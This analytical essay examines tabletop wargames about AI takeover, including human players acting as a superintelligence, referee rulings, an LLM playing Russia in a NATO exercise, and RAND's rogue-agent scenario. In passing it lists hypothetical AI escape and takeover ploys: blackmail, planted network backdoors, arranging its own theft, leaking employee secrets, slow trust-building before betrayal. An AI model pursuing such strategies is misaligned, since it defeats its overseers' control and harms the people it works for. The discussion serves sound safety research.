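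Some of these patterns follow from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, which helps explain why governments usually fell behind. The final rolls also make bad endings more likely, because several teams often finish together, each rolls separately, and the story ends badly if any of their systems is unsafe. If three teams finish and each has an 80% chance of safety, the chance that all three are safe is about 51% (0.8³). Someone had to choose these odds, although the players' decisions affect how many teams finish and which odds they face.

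The 43 games are also not independent pieces of evidence. The facilitators helped design the game, exchanged lessons between sessions and co-wrote the paper, and they had filled out a record form for only 17 of the games. In at least 39 games, some players worked in AI development or governance, or were training to. The paper acknowledges these limits. Its findings are best read as the considered opinions of three people who have watched many players think about the problem.

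The facilitators found that even American participants had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. In games that do have an AI player, that player has to impersonate a mind that has never been human, which is harder still, so nobody should expect the impersonation to be convincing.

### What a person brings to the part

The player and the AI they play differ most in how much thinking they can do. A summary of the scenario by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours describes a company running 300,000 copies of its best AI at 50 times human speed. Suppose a turn stands for three months, or about 2,190 hours. In that time each copy does the equivalent of 109,500 hours of human-speed thinking, and all of them together do about 33 billion, while the player has half an hour. Most copies would presumably be busy with the company's research, but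 a single copy planning an escape would still have the equivalent of 55 working years.

Taking turns also hides the AI's speed. The president and the AI each act once per round, but an AI running at 50 times human speed could react to a presidential order many times before the president heard about the first reaction. A referee could give the AI player extra turns, but one person would still have to decide how to use them.

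A single player also tends to give all the copies the same goals. In the game where China sought the pause, the AI player tried to avoid this by putting AIs with different instructions into conflict. One of the organizers said that the game had thousands or millions of AI factions, but the five largest controlled roughly 90% of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. He thought it reasonable to model one to four of them and treat the rest as a background nuisance. This may be the best that one player can do in an afternoon. But a game with a handful of factions can't reproduce the failure in the sepsis experiment, where nine cooperative copies did harm because each kept to its own part of the job.

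Players also use ploys they already know, such as blackmail, bribery and turning rivals against each other. A reader of *AI 2027* asked why the AI in the story lets its makers catch it and cut it off. The reader suggested it could have hidden a way back into the company's network, let a competitor steal a copy of it, or leaked embarrassing facts about the employees who wanted to slow down. An organizer of tabletop exercises replied that none of this had happened in them, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. He also doubted that all three ideas were low-risk for the AI.

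Finally, players want a good story. Another commenter warned that role-playing games about AI tend to follow a humanlike narrative and whatever is fun, especially where nobody knows what a real AI would do. An AI that spends two years doing excellent work and slowly taking on more responsibility would be dull to play, even though several earlier sections suggest that this is one of the likelier routes to power. A dramatic betrayal in the third round involves every player. Players could therefore expect an AI to show its hostility sooner than it really would, and so overestimate how much warning people would get.

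### Deciding what a superhuman plan achieves

A player can announce that the AI hacks a power grid, but the referee has to decide whether the attack succeeds. Referees can draw on some history when they judge ordinary politics. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of Intelligence Rising in Paris in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the team that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Other experts might disagree, but they could base their arguments on real embargoes and wars.

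A referee has no record of superhuman plans to judge by, and is no cleverer than the player. The referee can judge a plan that people can follow, but such a plan is a human one. If the player says only that the AI thinks of something brilliant, the referee can judge only the claim that a superintelligence would succeed. The players in Washington had to judge the same claim when they decided that they had lost.

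A referee could make the AI too weak or too strong, and Go illustrates both errors. Some expert commentators thought AlphaGo's move 37 was a mistake, so a referee with their knowledge might have ruled against a winning plan. The same referee would surely have ruled, also wrongly, that an amateur could not beat KataGo by letting it build a ring of stones.

Referees also have very little time. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* is a game designer's response to *The Endgame*, an exercise for about 40 people, three of whom play the AI. The designer complains that the game sets no explicit limit on what a team can do in a turn, so players can't tell what the referee will allow. Some players weren't sure whether the AI team represented a superintelligence or human criminals using powerful AI. A commenter who had played both this game and the AI Futures exercise wished that either could respond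 accurately to creative strategies, and felt limited by the quick, improvised rulings.

### If a person can win, could a real AI?

Adler's admission suggests an argument for taking the AI's victories seriously. A superintelligence could think of any plan Adler could, and probably better ones, so if Adler's plan would work, a real superintelligence would have at least as good a chance of succeeding. On this view, the games give a lower bound on the danger, and picturing the AI as a human genius does no harm because it can only make the AI in the game weaker than a real one.

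The first step is sound if the AI can also carry out each part of the plan at least as well as a person could. A superintelligence can do this almost by definition, but an earlier system with uneven abilities may not be able to. The reader's three untried strategies also support the argument, because they show that human players leave some promising moves unused.

A win for the AI in a tabletop exercise shows only that the referee let the plan work, not that it would work in reality. Suppose the plan has four steps: the AI must get money, rent computers, copy itself to them unnoticed, and persuade an official to stop the search. If each step has a 50% chance in reality, and the chances are independent, the whole plan succeeds about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). If a generous referee gives each step an 80% chance, the AI wins about 41% of games (0.8⁴). The true lower bound on the danger is still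 6%. An error that looks modest at each step makes the danger appear nearly seven times as large, and a longer plan would exaggerate it more.

Some games have rules that make the AI's victory nearly certain. The designer of the planned successor to *The Endgame* wants the AI to become virtually unstoppable once it reaches a high enough level, because a contest between equals would be boring and unlike the real danger. This may be a good way to teach people what an exponential threat feels like. But if the AI wins such a game, it wins because of the rule, so the result isn't evidence that a real AI would win.

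The argument also holds only if the players defending against the AI are at least as capable as real defenders. A player acting as president has no staff and only half an hour to deal with three months of events. A real president could use those months to call in experts, test a suspicious system or consult allies. But real governments can also be slower and more divided than a few people around a table, so it is unclear whether the players are weaker or stronger defenders. Players may also take risks that they would never take with real lives at stake.

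The lower-bound argument is strongest when the AI wins without doing anything superhuman that the referee has to approve. Mowshowitz concluded from his game that people will hand over decisions to AIs that merely appear helpful and aligned, because anyone who refuses will lose to a rival who accepts. The human players chose to hand over those decisions, and an AI far short of superintelligence could benefit from that choice. However, players who already expect governments and companies to give in to competition may act out that expectation. Mowshowitz had heard that the one time people with something like a national security background played, the game was more hopeful in important ways. One game isn't enough to settle whether players' expectations drive the result, but organizers could easily test this by giving the same opening to groups with different views.

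A human victory is even harder to interpret. When the pause succeeded, the person playing the AI may have missed a move that a superintelligence would have found. The argument gives no upper limit on what an AI could do, so an easy human win is poor evidence that a similar policy would be safe.

### A language model plays the Kremlin

Other exercises instead have an AI play people. In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a wargame in which ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 defense attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the scenario, which began with a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard under naval escort. The model's instructions weighted different Russian institutions and penalized escalation. It had to produce a single national decision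 in each of five turns.

The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia then judged how realistic the model's behavior was, and found it coherent and recognizable. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the model blocked the approach with armed coast guard ships, protested at the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged video footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. This split the NATO players between those who wanted to press on and those who feared losing the public argument. Some also said the speed of the model's responses kept them under constant pressure.

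But the experts found this Russia too rational. It never made a direct nuclear threat, never acted out of proportion and never used the personal back channels between leaders that the experts expected. It raised the pressure in regular steps whatever NATO did. Its plans ran too smoothly, without the corruption, supply problems and misleading reports that hamper real Russian operations. It also made factual mistakes, such as offering Poland better terms on liquefied gas, which Russia doesn't sell there.

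Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the escalation penalty and partly to language models' tendency to give reasonable, consensus-style answers. The instructions described Russia's institutions in detail but said little about Vladimir Putin's temperament. The calm, calculating adversary therefore came largely from how people had set up the game, so it is weak evidence that AIs are calm and calculating by nature. The model was already old in 2025, and newer models might do better with the same instructions.

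A gamemaster checked the model's moves only for obvious errors and impossibilities, so its operations met almost no friction. The experts noticed that the plans went too smoothly because they knew how Russian operations really go. A person playing a superintelligence in a game about AI takeover can get the same lenient treatment, but no expert at the table has seen a superintelligence carry out a plan, so nobody can object from experience that it went too smoothly.

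Several people have suggested better ways to cast the AI. One commenter on Mowshowitz's account thought that not having AIs play the AIs was a missed opportunity. Another, responding to the design for a successor to *The Endgame*, proposed letting an online crowd play the AI together. Either would let the AI side do more thinking than one person can in half an hour. Language models would also make games easier to repeat. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes software that lets language models play open-ended wargames, including fully automated ones that run many times. But repeating a game would only measure more precisely what follows from the referee's assumptions. A model would also have to guess how a superintelligence would behave, probably from the same stories that human players know.

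### Exercises that test the defenders

The RAND Corporation, a research organization, avoided the problem of people impersonating an AI by scripting the AI's actions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which participants played senior US national security officials. In the first turn, they faced a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. In the second, set about a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading around the world.

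Participants' preferred responses depended heavily on whom they blamed, and the actions they would have taken against China were incompatible with those they would have taken against a rogue AI. They wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly, backup systems for critical infrastructure, secure communications, and a plan written before the crisis. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once AI agents had spread that far.

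That last opinion depends on the script, which had already let the agents spread everywhere, but the other conclusions depend on it much less. A country that can't tell who is attacking it has a problem whether the attacker is an AI, a foreign army or a criminal gang. Smith and colleagues recommend games for exploring the structure of problems that nobody yet understands well. Used this way, an exercise can reveal a missing plan, an unclear line of authority or a policy that makes a rival more likely to attack. It can't show how likely an AI takeover is, because the people running the game set the chance of success at each contested step.

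The security officer at the water company could run a small exercise on the same principle. She could ask a colleague to play the pump agent, using only the accounts, commands and messages available to the real agent. An engineer from another company could referee and record each ruling as a claim that can be checked. If the colleague adds an unexplained job to the night shift's list and the referee rules that the crew would do it, the officer could test the ruling by putting a harmless but odd job on the real list and seeing whether anyone asks about it. If nobody does, she has found a weakness that a human intruder could also use.
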